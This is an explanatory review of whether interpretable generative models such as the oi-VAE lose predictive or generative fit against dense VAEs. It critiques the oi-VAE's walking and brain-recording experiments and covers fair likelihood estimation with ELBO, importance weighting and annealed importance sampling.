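# Testing whether an interpretable generative model predicts and generates as well as a dense one

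## What is claimed when a generative model is called interpretable at no cost in fit?

A generative model represents the probability distribution of some kind of data, and a computer can draw new examples from it. A model fitted to recordings of people walking gives high probability to poses like the recorded ones and low probability to others. Many generative models generate each observation from latent factors, which are variables that nobody measures. In a model of gene activity, for instance, a latent factor might stand for a biological process that switches many genes on together.

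Scientists often want a generative model's latent factors more than the new examples it produces, and a model can produce good examples even when its factors are hard to interpret. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) describes two approaches to this problem: researchers can try to explain a finished model, or they can build one whose internal parts are interpretable from the start. Those who take the second approach usually impose a restriction, such as letting each latent factor affect only a few parts of the data. Many also claim that the restriction does not reduce predictive fit.

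### A model of human poses

Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable VAEs for nonlinear group factor analysis*, used motion-capture recordings in which each frame consists of 59 joint angles at 29 joints. One pose is then a list x of 59 numbers. A simple generative model of such poses has two lines:

z ~ N(0, I)

x ~ N(f(z), D)

In the first line, the model draws the latent factors z, say 16 of them, independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, called the prior. In the second line, a neural network f, the decoder, turns the 16 numbers into 59 average joint angles, and the model adds noise to each angle. The matrix D holds the noise variance of every angle. Because D is diagonal, the noise in one angle is independent of the noise in another. If the left arm swings forward with the right leg, the model can only reproduce that through the factors.

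To find how probable the model makes a given pose, one has to average over every setting of the factors that might have produced it:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

With a neural network for f this integral has no usable formula. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got round the problem with the variational autoencoder, or VAE. It adds a second network, the encoder, which takes a pose and returns a distribution q(z|x) over the factors that probably generated it, normally a mean and a variance for each factor. Whatever the encoder, the following identity holds:

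log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) is therefore never larger than the true log-likelihood. Kingma and Welling (2019) stress in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* that the gap between the two is exactly the encoder's error, measured as the KL divergence between its distribution over the factors and the true posterior. Two models with the same ELBO can therefore differ in likelihood, so careful comparisons use better estimates of the likelihood.

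Training a VAE means adjusting both networks to raise the ELBO, which splits into two terms:

ELBO(x) = E_q[ log p(x|z) ] − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The left-hand term measures reconstruction. The encoder estimates factors from a pose, the decoder turns them back into joint angles, and the term falls in proportion to the squared error divided by the noise variance. If the angles run from 0 to 1 and the noise in a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of 0.2 in that angle lowers the term by 2 nats compared with an exact reconstruction. A nat is the unit of log-likelihood when using natural logarithms.

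The KL term penalizes the information that the encoder puts into the factors. For one factor with encoder mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 give a penalty of about 0.82 nats. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, because that distribution is the prior and carries no information about the pose. A factor is worth using when it improves reconstruction by more than its penalty.

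An ordinary VAE lets every latent factor affect every joint angle, which makes it the natural dense baseline for judging a restricted model. Its decoder can learn that some factor does not affect the head, but nothing in its design encourages this.

### Sparse decoders, sparse codes and independent factors

Authors use "interpretable" and "disentangled" for at least three different properties of a generative model, and they often argue for one property and then draw a conclusion about another.

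In a **sparse decoder**, each factor affects only a few observed variables or groups of variables. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines sparsity for any smooth decoder by the set of pairs of an observed variable i and a factor j for which the derivative ∂f_i/∂z_j is nonzero for at least one setting of the factors. With 59 angles and 16 factors, this set contains all 944 possible pairs for a fully dense decoder and few of them for a sparse one.

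A reader can then list the joints that a given factor can move, or the factors that can move a given joint. If no link runs from factor 3 to the head, changing factor 3 cannot turn the head. Statisticians have long read linear factor models this way, treating the non-zero entries in a factor's column of weights as a group of features that belong together. The list doesn't show how the joints move, since the same three leg joints could be bending for a step or a squat. Interpreting the list also requires each variable to keep its meaning from one example to the next. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) note in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* that this is true of genes but not of pixels in photographs.

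A **sparse code** is a representation in which few factors are active for any one example. The code may be very sparse while the decoder is fully dense. For example, a factor for crouching could be zero in every walking frame but shift all 59 angles when active. A sparse code helps identify which few factors account for the pose in a particular frame and which other frames share a factor. Ainsworth and colleagues say they aren't after this property, and argue that it adds no interpretability to the process that generates the data. That seems a little too strong, because a short list of active factors helps somewhat to explain a single pose. But they are right that a sparse code doesn't limit what each factor does to the body.

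Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of sparsity by adding each separately to existing models and scoring how closely the learned factors matched the known ones in image benchmarks. For a VAE variant on images of coloured shapes, the score was 0.484 with neither penalty, 0.477 with a penalty on the code and 0.575 with a penalty on the decoder's links. But for a diffusion model on another image set, the code penalty scored slightly higher, 0.684 against 0.667. Each setting used three random seeds and the scores varied widely, so the results are stronger evidence that the penalties have different effects than that either one is preferable.

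**Statistical independence** means that knowing the value of one factor gives no information about the others. It makes a model easier to manipulate, because a user can turn one factor up and leave the rest alone without creating a combination that is unusual under the prior. But the prior N(0, I) builds independence into the dense baseline as well, so independence can't distinguish a readable model from a dense one. It also doesn't determine what the factors are.

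A toy body with two joints shows why. Let the left knee angle be z₁ plus noise and the right knee angle z₂ plus noise. Each factor bends one knee. Now define two new factors:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The factors u₁ and u₂ are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In terms of these factors, the left knee is (u₁ + u₂)/√2 plus noise and the right knee is (u₁ − u₂)/√2 plus noise. Each factor now moves both knees, but the distribution of poses is unchanged. Moran and Aragam give the general result that, in linear models with a standard normal prior, any rotation of the factors leaves the likelihood unchanged. Fit alone therefore cannot favour either version, however much data there is. A preference for sparse decoders favours the version with one knee per factor, because it has two links and the rotated version has four.

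Factors can also be correlated when each is linked to only a few joints. In walking, the arms and legs swing together, so a model might have one factor for the arms and another for the legs, each with a short list of joints, and let the two factors be correlated. Moran and colleagues allow this. In one of their simulations the two true factors had a correlation of 0.6, and their sparse model still recovered which variable depended on which factor. Ainsworth and colleagues argue that penalising the links between factors and joints forces a representation with minimal correlation between factors, but this doesn't follow from the penalty.

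### Three ways for the claim to fail

The claim is about a decade old. Whitney (2016), in *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models*, presented methods that give readable representations with "little or no penalty to performance". Two years later, Ainsworth and colleagues concluded that interpretability "does not appear to come at the cost of expressivity". *Decafs* (Jain, Varshney and colleagues, 2026) reported interpretable control over generated images and molecules, along with strong generation results that were better than those of the image generator StyleGAN on two simple image sets. By contrast, *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) describes its method as balancing a trade-off. The method ties some factors to known physical properties and leaves the others entangled to preserve accuracy.

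"Performance", "expressivity" and "generation" are not the same quantity, and a test needs to know which one is at stake. For a generative model the claim comes to three statements:

- People can understand the factors.
- The model's held-out log-likelihood, meaning the log probability or density it gives to data not used in training, is no worse than the dense baseline's.
- Its samples are no worse either. This covers unconditional samples, which start from factors drawn from the prior, and conditional samples, which start from some observed data, such as half of a pose.

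Whitney's criterion for understanding a representation is that a person should be able to predict how a change in the data would change the representation, and how a change in the representation would change the data. He distinguishes this from disentanglement, in which separate factors capture separate sources of variation. In his example, the best-separated factor in a model of share prices might be a blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and guesses about interest rates. This blend would be a real source of variation but still hard for anyone to understand.

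The only problem with the rotated knees is that people can't understand them. Their likelihood and samples exactly match those of the readable version, so comparing fit would never reveal the difference.

It is easy to build a model with the opposite failure, one that is interpretable but fits poorly. If each of the 29 joints has its own factor, anyone can say what every factor does. But the prior makes the factors independent and the noise is independent too, so joints that share no factor vary independently. The model therefore doesn't capture how arms and legs move together. It gives real walking poses a lower likelihood than a decent dense model would, and many of its samples don't look like a person walking.

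A model can also have a good likelihood and poor samples, or the reverse. If we alter a good model of poses so that half of its samples are impossible bodies, the density it gives to a real pose falls by at most half. This lowers the log-likelihood of that pose by no more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, roughly a third of the loss from the single bad knee angle earlier. Conversely, a model that stores its training frames and replays them with almost no noise will produce a believable pose every time, but it will give a tiny density to a new pose that falls between the stored ones. Kingma and Welling describe a milder version of this mismatch in real families of models: generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce samples that a second network can't tell from real data, tend to make sharper images but miss parts of the data, while VAEs make more diffuse images and do better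 on likelihood.

There are sound reasons to expect a readable model to fit worse than a dense one, and sound reasons not to. Any sparse decoder is also a dense decoder with some links set to zero, so the best dense model is at least as good as the best sparse one. If the body couples two joints in a way that the sparse model rules out, more data will not repair the loss. In practice, however, the model has to be chosen using a limited set of recordings, and a larger class of models leaves more room to fit accidents of those recordings. A correct restriction reduces this overfitting because it discards only models that were wrong anyway. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) shows formally, for classifiers, that a restriction can never lower the error of the best available model but may lower the error that comes from choosing a model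 on limited data. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger for a given dataset.

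## How was the claim tested on walking and brain recordings?

The output-interpretable VAE (oi-VAE) is the model behind the 2018 conclusion that a model can be interpretable without losing expressivity. This section describes its tests in full because they provide several kinds of evidence on one dataset: held-out likelihood, small training sets, conditional and unconditional samples, and lists of what each factor does. Ainsworth and colleagues released the paper in February 2018. Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues (2018) presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) under a new title, *oi-VAE*, with the same abstract. The settings and numbers below come from the February version.

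### A separate decoder for each joint

An oi-VAE divides the observed variables into groups. In the walking data each of the 29 joints is a group of one to three angles. Every group has its own small decoder, and all the decoders take the same factors z as their starting point. A latent-to-group matrix W⁽ᵍ⁾ sits between the factors and the decoder for group g:

x⁽ᵍ⁾ ~ N( f_g( W⁽ᵍ⁾ z ), D_g )

For the walking data, each joint's matrix has eight rows and 16 columns, one for each factor. Multiplying the matrix by z turns the 16 factors into eight numbers. For the left knee, the decoder then turns those eight numbers into the knee's angle. Column j holds the eight weights that connect factor j to the joint. If all eight are zero, factor j cannot affect that joint, whatever the decoder does. Across the 29 joints, there are 464 columns.

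A penalty on each weight separately would not be enough. It might set five of the eight weights in a column to zero and leave the factor connected to the joint through the other three. The group lasso instead penalizes the length of the whole column, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + w₈²), which tends to remove all eight weights or none. Training then maximizes

ELBO + log p(θ) − λ Σ ‖w‖

where the sum runs over all 464 columns, λ sets the strength of the penalty and θ stands for the remaining weights of the decoders.

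Ainsworth and colleagues derive this penalty from a prior distribution on the weights. Each column has a normal prior with its own variance, and the variance has a gamma prior. Averaging over the variances gives the column a density proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖), whose logarithm is the group lasso penalty. They also tried estimating the variances along with everything else, but this took longer to converge and produced less sparse models.

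### How a link becomes exactly zero

Ordinary gradient descent makes weights small but almost never exactly zero, so someone would have to choose a cutoff below which a link no longer counts. Ainsworth and colleagues avoid this with a proximal step. After each gradient step of size η, the algorithm shortens every column by ηλ, and any column that is already shorter than ηλ becomes zero:

w ← (w / ‖w‖) · max(0, ‖w‖ − ηλ)

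Suppose ηλ is 0.1. A column with the weights 0.3 and 0.4 and zeros elsewhere has length 0.5, so the proximal step shortens it to 0.4 and the weights become 0.24 and 0.32. A column with the weights 0.03 and 0.04 has length 0.05, so the step sets both weights to zero and removes the link. The next gradient step can make the column nonzero again, but the following proximal step returns it to zero unless the gradient at that point is larger than λ. The link is therefore restored only if lengthening its column improves the rest of the objective faster than the penalty grows.

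The penalty applies to W but not to the layers after it, which leaves a loophole. If the decoder is linear, halving W and doubling the next layer's weights gives the same joint angles for half the penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero with every link still in place. The training objective therefore includes the term log p(θ), a standard normal prior on the later weights, which penalizes large values there.

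If a path through the network has a positive weight w in the matrix and a positive weight v in the next layer, dividing w by c and multiplying v by c leaves the output unchanged. The total penalty becomes λw/c + ½c²v², which is lowest when c³ = λw/v², so the rescaling has a limit. But the length of a column still depends partly on how training has divided the scale between the two layers, so it is only a rough measure of how far a factor moves a joint.

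### A test with a known answer

Ainsworth and colleagues first tried the method on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. In each image, one randomly chosen row had a brightness of 0.5 and the others 0, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to every pixel. They made each row a group and gave the model eight factors. With λ = 1, the model linked each factor to exactly one row.

They then set λ to 0, which removes the penalty but keeps a separate decoder for each row. The training and test errors were nearly the same as with the penalty. This is an example of the rotated-knees problem, because only the penalty favours the version with one row per factor.

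When given 16 factors, twice as many as it needed, the model used only eight. The paper does report likelihoods for this experiment. The penalized model reached 100.1 nats on test images, while a model without the penalty or the prior on the later weights reached 95.4. The gap was just as large on the training images, 99.9 against 95.1, so overfitting doesn't explain it, since that would have given the unpenalized model the higher training score. Incomplete training is a likelier cause. Because both terms were removed at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

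The likelihoods are also suspiciously high. Because the recipe for the images is known, one can work out the best average log-likelihood any model could achieve. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 allows about 1.58 nats per pixel, or 100.9 for 64 pixels. (Log densities can be positive because a density can be greater than 1.) Not knowing which of the eight rows will be bright lowers this by ln 8, or 2.1 nats. The maximum is therefore about 98.8, and both figures for the penalized model are above it. The authors generated 2,048 images, and chance would move the average over that many by only about 0.1 nats.

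The simplest explanation is that these figures are the reconstruction term of the ELBO, without the KL term. Reconstruction alone can reach 100 nats on these images. The paper describes how the reconstruction term was estimated, with a single draw of the factors, but gives no separate estimate of log p(x). If the walking figures were computed in the same way, they also measure how well a model reconstructs a pose given to its encoder, rather than the probability the model assigns to that pose.

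### Twelve recordings of one person

The walking data come from Carnegie Mellon University's motion-capture database. All 12 recordings are of the same person. Ten were available for training, and the other two, an ordinary walk and a brisk walk, were used for testing. The ten training walks contain 3,791 frames, but successive frames show almost the same pose, so they are less varied than 3,791 independent poses would be. The database labels two of the ten as slow walks, so when a model was trained on one or two randomly selected recordings, the gait in its training data may have differed somewhat depending on the selection.

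Ainsworth and colleagues trained on 1, 2, 5 or 10 walks. They used oi-VAEs with 4, 8 and 16 factors and an ordinary VAE with 16. These are their test log-likelihoods, where higher is better:

| Test recording | Model | 1 training walk | 2 walks | 5 walks | 10 walks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary walk | VAE, 16 factors | −3,518 | −251 | 18 | 114 |
| Ordinary walk | oi-VAE, 4 factors | −2,722 | −214 | 27 | 70 |
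| Ordinary walk | oi-VAE, 8 factors | −3,196 | −195 | 29 | 75 |
| Ordinary walk | oi-VAE, 16 factors | −3,550 | −188 | 31 | 108 |
| Brisk walk | VAE, 16 factors | −723,795 | −15,413,445 | −19,302,644 | −19,303,072 |
| Brisk walk | oi-VAE, 4 factors | −664,608 | −13,438,602 | −19,289,548 | −19,302,680 |
| Brisk walk | oi-VAE, 8 factors | −283,352 | −10,305,693 | −19,356,218 | −19,302,764 |
| Brisk walk | oi-VAE, 16 factors | −198,663 | −6,781,047 | −19,299,964 | −19,302,924 |

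The authors conclude that the penalty leads to "as good or better performance across various metrics of model fit" and helps most when training data are scarce. Results on the ordinary walk support this only in part. With 16 factors in each model, the oi-VAE is 32 nats worse than the dense model after one training walk, 63 better after two, 13 better after five and 6 worse after ten. The oi-VAE therefore does worse with the most data and also with the least, where a restriction should help most.

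The paper describes the differences at ten walks as "little to no", but it set no threshold beforehand. If the figures are averages per frame, 114 nats over 59 angles corresponds to a typical error of about 3.5% of an angle's range, and losing 6 nats makes the errors about a tenth larger. Many users would accept this for a readable model. The oi-VAEs with 8 and 4 factors are 39 and 44 nats behind the VAE. These gaps are harder to dismiss, and they matter because a scientist who wants a short list of factors would choose one of those models.

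After one walk, the best model is the oi-VAE with 4 factors, at −2,722, and the oi-VAEs get worse as factors are added. This looks like an effect of the number of factors rather than of sparsity. A VAE with 4 factors might have done equally well, but the authors trained the VAE in only one size. On the ordinary walk, an oi-VAE is marked as best in three of the table's four columns, but each column has three oi-VAE entries and only one VAE entry.

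The models trained on less data may also have been trained for fewer steps. Ainsworth and colleagues report 1,000 passes through the training data in batches of 64 frames, which is about 60,000 steps on all ten walks but about 6,000 on a single walk of average length. With their settings, each proximal step shortens a column by 0.0001, so the penalty could shorten a column by at most about 0.6 in the short run and about 6 in the long one. If they kept these settings for every amount of data, the models trained on one walk had a tenth of the updates as well as a tenth of the frames, and the penalty was applied to the sparse model fewer times.

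### The brisk walk

On the brisk walk, the oi-VAE with 16 factors beats the VAE at every amount of training data. It leads by about 525,000 nats when trained on one walk and by more than 8.6 million when trained on two. Ainsworth and colleagues call these improvements dramatic and attribute them to the penalty, which they think helps when the training recordings don't cover the full range of movement.

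But both models are failing on the brisk walk. Every model gets far worse as the number of training walks rises from one to two to five, although more recordings of the same person should help, or at least do little harm. With ten, three of the four are slightly worse than with five, and the oi-VAE with 8 factors is slightly better. The same models improve steadily on the ordinary walk. Scores can reach the millions because a normal distribution with very small noise gives a tiny density to even a moderate error, so one or two badly predicted angles can account for nearly the whole total.

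With ten training walks, all four models score about −19.3 million. The three oi-VAEs lead the VAE by between 148 and 392 nats, at most about 0.002% of the total. Such close agreement between models of different sizes and designs suggests that a shared problem determines the score, perhaps an angle that hardly moved in the training walks but did move in the brisk one. The large leads after one and two walks may then mean only that the sparse model was slower to become overconfident about such an angle. That is a real advantage, but the size of the lead is weak evidence of how well either model represents brisk walking.

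### What the dense baseline leaves out

Unlike an oi-VAE, an ordinary VAE has no group lasso penalty and uses one decoder for the whole body instead of one for each joint. Either difference could improve or reduce the fit. Training a model with separate decoders and no penalty on the same walks would separate their effects. Ainsworth and colleagues ran that comparison on the artificial bars but not on the walking data.

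The decoders may also differ in the range of functions they can represent. For the walking data, the appendix gives a single decoder formula, which applies the S-shaped function tanh to the inputs and then takes a weighted sum. In an oi-VAE, those inputs are the eight mixtures W⁽ᵍ⁾z, so factors are combined before tanh is applied. If the VAE applied the same formula directly to z, each of its angles would be a sum of 16 separate curves, one for each factor, so the effect of one factor could not depend on the value of another.

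The dense model would then have 944 decoder weights, compared with 4,184 in the oi-VAE before any pruning. The argument that the best dense model is at least as good as the best sparse one assumes that they otherwise have the same design, so it wouldn't apply with these decoders. Even if the two models performed equally well, sparsity could have hurt the oi-VAE's performance and its more flexible decoders could have made up for it.

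Each entry in the table comes from one test recording and is reported without error bars. At least three sources of variation could matter for a difference of 6 or 13 nats: the random starting weights, the choice of training walks and the choice of test walk. Repeating the experiment would take little compute by current standards. Ainsworth, Foti and colleagues have published the code for *oi-vae*, including scripts for the bars and motion capture experiments, although it was written for a version of PyTorch that is long out of date. Moran and colleagues later ran the model on other data as a baseline for their own sparse VAE.

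### Poses drawn from the model

To draw conditional samples, Ainsworth and colleagues passed each frame of the held-out ordinary walk through the encoder, drew 32 sets of factors from the distribution it returned, and decoded each set into a pose. This gave 32 variations on each original pose. They observe that the variation in the oi-VAE's poses follows the gait and doesn't look like arbitrary noise, and they illustrate this with samples from the oi-VAE only.

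This is an easier test than completing a pose from half of it, because the encoder receives the whole frame. The spread of the samples also depends on the encoder's estimated uncertainty. If the encoder returned nearly the same factors each time for a given test frame, the model would produce 32 almost perfect copies of that frame. The copies would all look realistic but would show only that the model can reconstruct its input.

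The unconditional samples are more informative because they are generated without a real pose. The researchers trained a VAE and an oi-VAE on all ten walks, then drew 100 sets of factors from the prior for each model and decoded them. They judged some of the VAE's poses physically impossible, and others reminded them of Monty Python's "Ministry of Silly Walks" sketch. They judged all the oi-VAE's poses physically plausible, and the poses seemed representative of walking.

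This is probably the paper's best evidence that the sparse model is the better generator, and it comes from a case where the VAE has the higher test score. If that score measures only reconstruction, the two results are easy to reconcile. A VAE can reconstruct well when its encoder places the factors in a few regions, even if most draws from the prior fall outside those regions, where the decoder was never trained. The KL term discourages this mismatch, but a reconstruction score doesn't include that term.

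The comparison still depends on the authors' judgement. They knew which model had produced each pose, and they don't report how many poses were implausible or give a rule for identifying them. The main text shows what they call a representative subset, though the supplement has all 100. Physical plausibility is also a weaker standard than resemblance to walking. A body with both legs swung forward is anatomically possible but doesn't occur in a normal walk, and a sparse decoder with independent factors could easily produce that pose if no factor linked the two legs.

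According to the oi-VAE paper, the model's samples are better because its decoders can focus on local correlations, such as those within a limb. This is plausible, but it supports giving each joint its own decoder as much as it supports penalizing links. As with the likelihoods, we can't tell which feature improved the samples without testing a model that has only one of them.

### Naming the factors

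To assess interpretability, Ainsworth and colleagues drew a heatmap of how strongly each factor was linked to each joint. They report that factors became more local as their number increased. In the 4-factor model, one factor combined the head and neck with the left fingers and thumb, while in the 16-factor model, one factor covered only the head and neck. Joints that barely move in walking, such as the clavicles and toes, lost almost all their links in all three models.

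They also listed the three joints most strongly linked to each factor of the 16-factor model. Sorted by part of the body, the lists are:

| Part of the body | Factors | Three most strongly linked joints |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 2, 10 | head and both parts of the neck |
| Trunk | 6, 11, 14 | thorax, upper and lower back |
| Left arm | 3 | upper arm, hand, thumb |
| Left arm | 4 | upper arm, lower arm, wrist |
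| Right arm | 9 | upper arm, lower arm, wrist |
| Left leg | 1 | upper leg, lower leg, foot |
| Both legs | 5 | both lower legs, left upper leg |
| Both legs | 15 | both upper legs, right lower leg |
| Both legs | 16 | both feet, right upper leg |
| Mixed | 13 | thorax, lower back, right upper leg |
| Mixed | 7 | upper back, left hand and thumb |
| Mixed | 12 | root of the skeleton, left upper leg, right foot |
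| Mixed | 8 | head, upper neck, lower back |

Most of the 16 factors make anatomical sense. Nine stay within one limb, the trunk, or the head and neck, and three more join the two legs, as expected in walking. The other four are harder to interpret. For example, it isn't obvious why the left hand and thumb should go with the upper back. The model had no information about which joints are neighbours, so the anatomical groupings come from the recordings.

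The lists don't show how factors involving the same joints differ. Three factors have the thorax and the upper and lower back at the top of their lists, and two have the head and neck. One of the trunk factors might bend the spine and another twist it, or all three might be arbitrary mixtures of bending and twisting. According to the paper's conclusion, a further penalty could discourage redundant factors.

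A list of the top three joints also isn't direct evidence of sparsity. Any decoder with a latent-to-group matrix would give one, even if every factor affected all 29 joints. The group lasso adds exact zeros, and a count of those would have been more direct evidence. The paper's claim that it is "not even possible" to make such images or lists for a VAE is too strong. One could vary each factor in a trained VAE and rank the joints by how far they move. The same measurement would have been useful for the oi-VAE, where column length can mislead because of the scaling between layers.

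### Brain recordings

The second real dataset comes from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. One person listened to two streams of sound and attended to one of them, in 106 trials of 385 time points each. The roughly 41,000 time points were treated as independent observations. Activity was estimated over the surface of the cortex and averaged within each of about 40 regions from a standard brain map, which left 44 numbers per time point. The groups therefore contain little more than one number each, so the separate decoders have almost no structure within a group to exploit.

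They fitted an oi-VAE with 20 factors and report that each factor influenced a sparse subset of regions. They matched two factors to known brain networks. Factor 6 covered regions of the dorsal attention network, which is involved in directing attention to a location, and factor 15 covered regions of the default mode network, including the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex. Finding an attention network is reasonable because the task involved attending to sounds.

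Ainsworth and colleagues report no held-out likelihood, samples or dense baseline for the brain data, so that experiment does not show whether interpretability made the model worse at predicting or generating. The paper's only evidence on that point comes from the bars and from 12 recordings of one person walking.

The training settings give another reason to doubt the sparsity itself. The main text gives λ = 1 and 10,000 training steps, while the appendix gives λ = 10 and 40 passes through the data, or about 6,400 steps. With a step size of one millionth for the latent-to-group matrices, all the proximal steps together could shorten a column by at most about 0.06, even with the larger λ. They could therefore have zeroed only columns that were already short or that the gradient steps had made short.

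The authors judged interpretability by inspecting the factors, and found some meaningful because they matched known networks. With 20 factors and many known networks, some could match by chance, and the authors did not estimate how many would. In the appendix, they also ranked the factors by total link strength. They found the three strongest, numbers 2, 5 and 11, "harder to interpret than some of the others presented", although they thought factor 11 resembled the ventral stream, a visual pathway.

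They infer that link strength may be a poor guide to which factors are interpretable. They also point out that the strongest components in other analyses of brain recordings are often artifacts such as eye movements and heartbeats. Both points are reasonable, but two recognizable networks don't make the whole model interpretable if the factors that most influence its output are the ones the researchers find hardest to interpret.

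## How can the held-out fit of two models be compared fairly?

The walking scores in the oi-VAE paper each come from a single recording. They may measure reconstruction rather than likelihood, and a few badly predicted angles may dominate them. To avoid these problems, an experiment needs a score that comes equally close to the true log-likelihood for both models, and enough independent recordings to show how large the difference between the models could be.

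### Reconstruction leaves out the cost of the factors

The simplest score is the reconstruction error, the distance between an observation and the decoder's output for the factors the encoder chose. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) describes a version for generators without an encoder, which searches for the factors whose output is closest to a test image. Neither version penalizes factors that are improbable under the prior, so a model with enough factors can score well by copying its input almost exactly, even if it is a poor model of the data.

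The reconstruction log-likelihood, which is the left-hand term of the ELBO, takes the noise into account but has the same fault. Suppose one joint angle, after rescaling, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Model A doesn't use its latent factor, so all the variation is noise. In model B, the factor accounts for 99% of the variance, and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both models give the angle the same distribution, so both have an average log-likelihood of −1.42 nats. But if each has a perfect encoder, the reconstruction log-likelihood is −1.42 nats for model A and 0.88 nats for model B.

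The difference of 2.30 nats is the KL term, which penalises model B for the information in its factor. The ELBO subtracts that term, so both models score −1.42. When a sparse model is compared with a dense one, a penalty on links may well change how much information the factors carry, so a reconstruction score could favour either model for reasons unrelated to fit.

### A loose bound can reverse a ranking

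The ELBO equals the log-likelihood only when the encoder is perfect. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) trained a VAE on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then discarded its encoder and trained new ones for the same decoder. They made the new encoders deliberately weak by giving them no hidden layers. The estimated log-likelihood was −84.7 nats each time, since the generative model hadn't changed. The ELBO was −129.8 nats with an encoder that returned an independent normal distribution for each factor and −98.0 with one that could return more complicated distributions, a difference of 32 nats that came entirely from the encoder.

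Cremer and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts:

log p(x) − ELBO = [ log p(x) − ELBO* ] + [ ELBO* − ELBO ]

Here ELBO* is the bound from fitting a distribution in the encoder's family to each example separately. The left bracket is the approximation gap, which remains because even the best distribution in that family may not match the true posterior. The right bracket is the amortization gap, which arises because one network produces the distributions for all examples. For the weakest encoder above, the amortization gap accounts for 43.2 of the 45.1 nats.

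The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood can differ enough between two models to reverse their ranking. On a simplified set of small colour photographs, a VAE with a simple encoder had a worse ELBO than one with a more flexible encoder (−869.1 against −864.3 nats) but a better estimated log-likelihood (−816.9 against −820.6 nats). The comparison used only 100 training images and has no error bars, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

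A sparse decoder may gain an unfair advantage in this way. In the example of the body with two knees, the noise might have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the left knee and 1 in the right. With one factor per knee, the factors are independent given the pose. An encoder that returns a separate mean and variance for each factor can then match the posterior exactly, and the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. In the rotated version, each factor moves both knees. The left-knee angle determines the sum of the factors precisely, while the noisier right-knee angle constrains their difference much less, so the factors are strongly correlated given the pose. The same kind of encoder can't represent that correlation, and its best possible ELBO is 1.29 nats below the log-likelihood. The two versions have identical likelihoods, but the sparse one appears to fit better when they are compared by ELBO.

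Encoders can overfit too, which complicates comparisons on held-out data. In every model that Cremer and colleagues followed through training on pictures of clothing, the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. A VAE with an enlarged encoder had about the same held-out likelihood as one with a more flexible encoder distribution, but a much lower held-out ELBO. A dense model might therefore seem to generalize badly when only its encoder does, especially if training data are scarce. The remedy is to refit the encoder's distribution to each test example, or to use an estimate that depends less on the encoder.

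### Averaging before taking the logarithm

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, proposed a bound that tolerates a mediocre encoder. It draws k sets of factors from the encoder, gives each set a weight, and averages the weights before taking the logarithm:

L_k(x) = E[ log( (1/k) Σ p(x, zᵢ) / q(zᵢ|x) ) ]

With k = 1, this is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues prove that a larger k never lowers the bound, and that the bound approaches log p(x) as k grows if the weights have an upper limit.

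Suppose an encoder proposes good factors for a pose one time in five. A good draw has a weight of 5 times p(x), and a bad one has a weight of e⁻²⁰ times p(x). The ELBO averages the logarithms of the weights, so the bad draws dominate and it falls 15.7 nats below log p(x). L_k averages the weights before taking the logarithm, so the bad draws contribute almost nothing. With 5,000 draws, about 1,000 are good and L_k is within a thousandth of a nat of log p(x). *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) showed that L_k is itself an ordinary ELBO for a more complex distribution over the factors than the one the encoder returns.

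Burda and colleagues scored all their models with 5,000 draws per test image, and *VampPrior Unleashed* (2026) still uses that number. It isn't always enough, because if the encoder almost never proposes good factors for an unusual pose, several thousand draws may not include any.

### Moving gradually from the prior to the posterior

Annealed importance sampling (AIS) can do without the encoder altogether. It starts from the prior and moves towards the posterior through a long series of intermediate distributions, each proportional to

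p(z) p(x|z)^β

where β rises from 0 to 1. At 0 this is the prior, and at 1 it has the shape of the posterior. The algorithm draws factors from the prior and starts with a weight of 1. Each time β rises by a small amount δ, it multiplies the weight by p(x|z)^δ and then moves the factors by a random step suited to the new distribution. The final weight, averaged over several such chains, is an unbiased estimate of p(x).

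The logarithm of that estimate tends to be too low. It can be too high by chance, but the probability of overshooting by more than b nats is below e⁻ᵇ, or less than 1% for 5 nats. AIS therefore gives a lower bound in practice, as importance weighting does. When both are available, the higher estimate is usually more accurate.

Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, compared AIS with two cheaper estimates. They used 16 chains and 10,000 intermediate distributions for each test digit, against 200,000 draws for the importance-weighted bound. The other estimate, kernel density estimation, draws a million sets of factors from the prior and averages the density that they give to the test digit. These are the results for two VAEs of different sizes, in nats:

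| Model | Kernel density | Importance-weighted bound | AIS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VAE, 50 factors | 351 | 826 | 991 |
| VAE, 10 factors | 409 | 486 | 705 |

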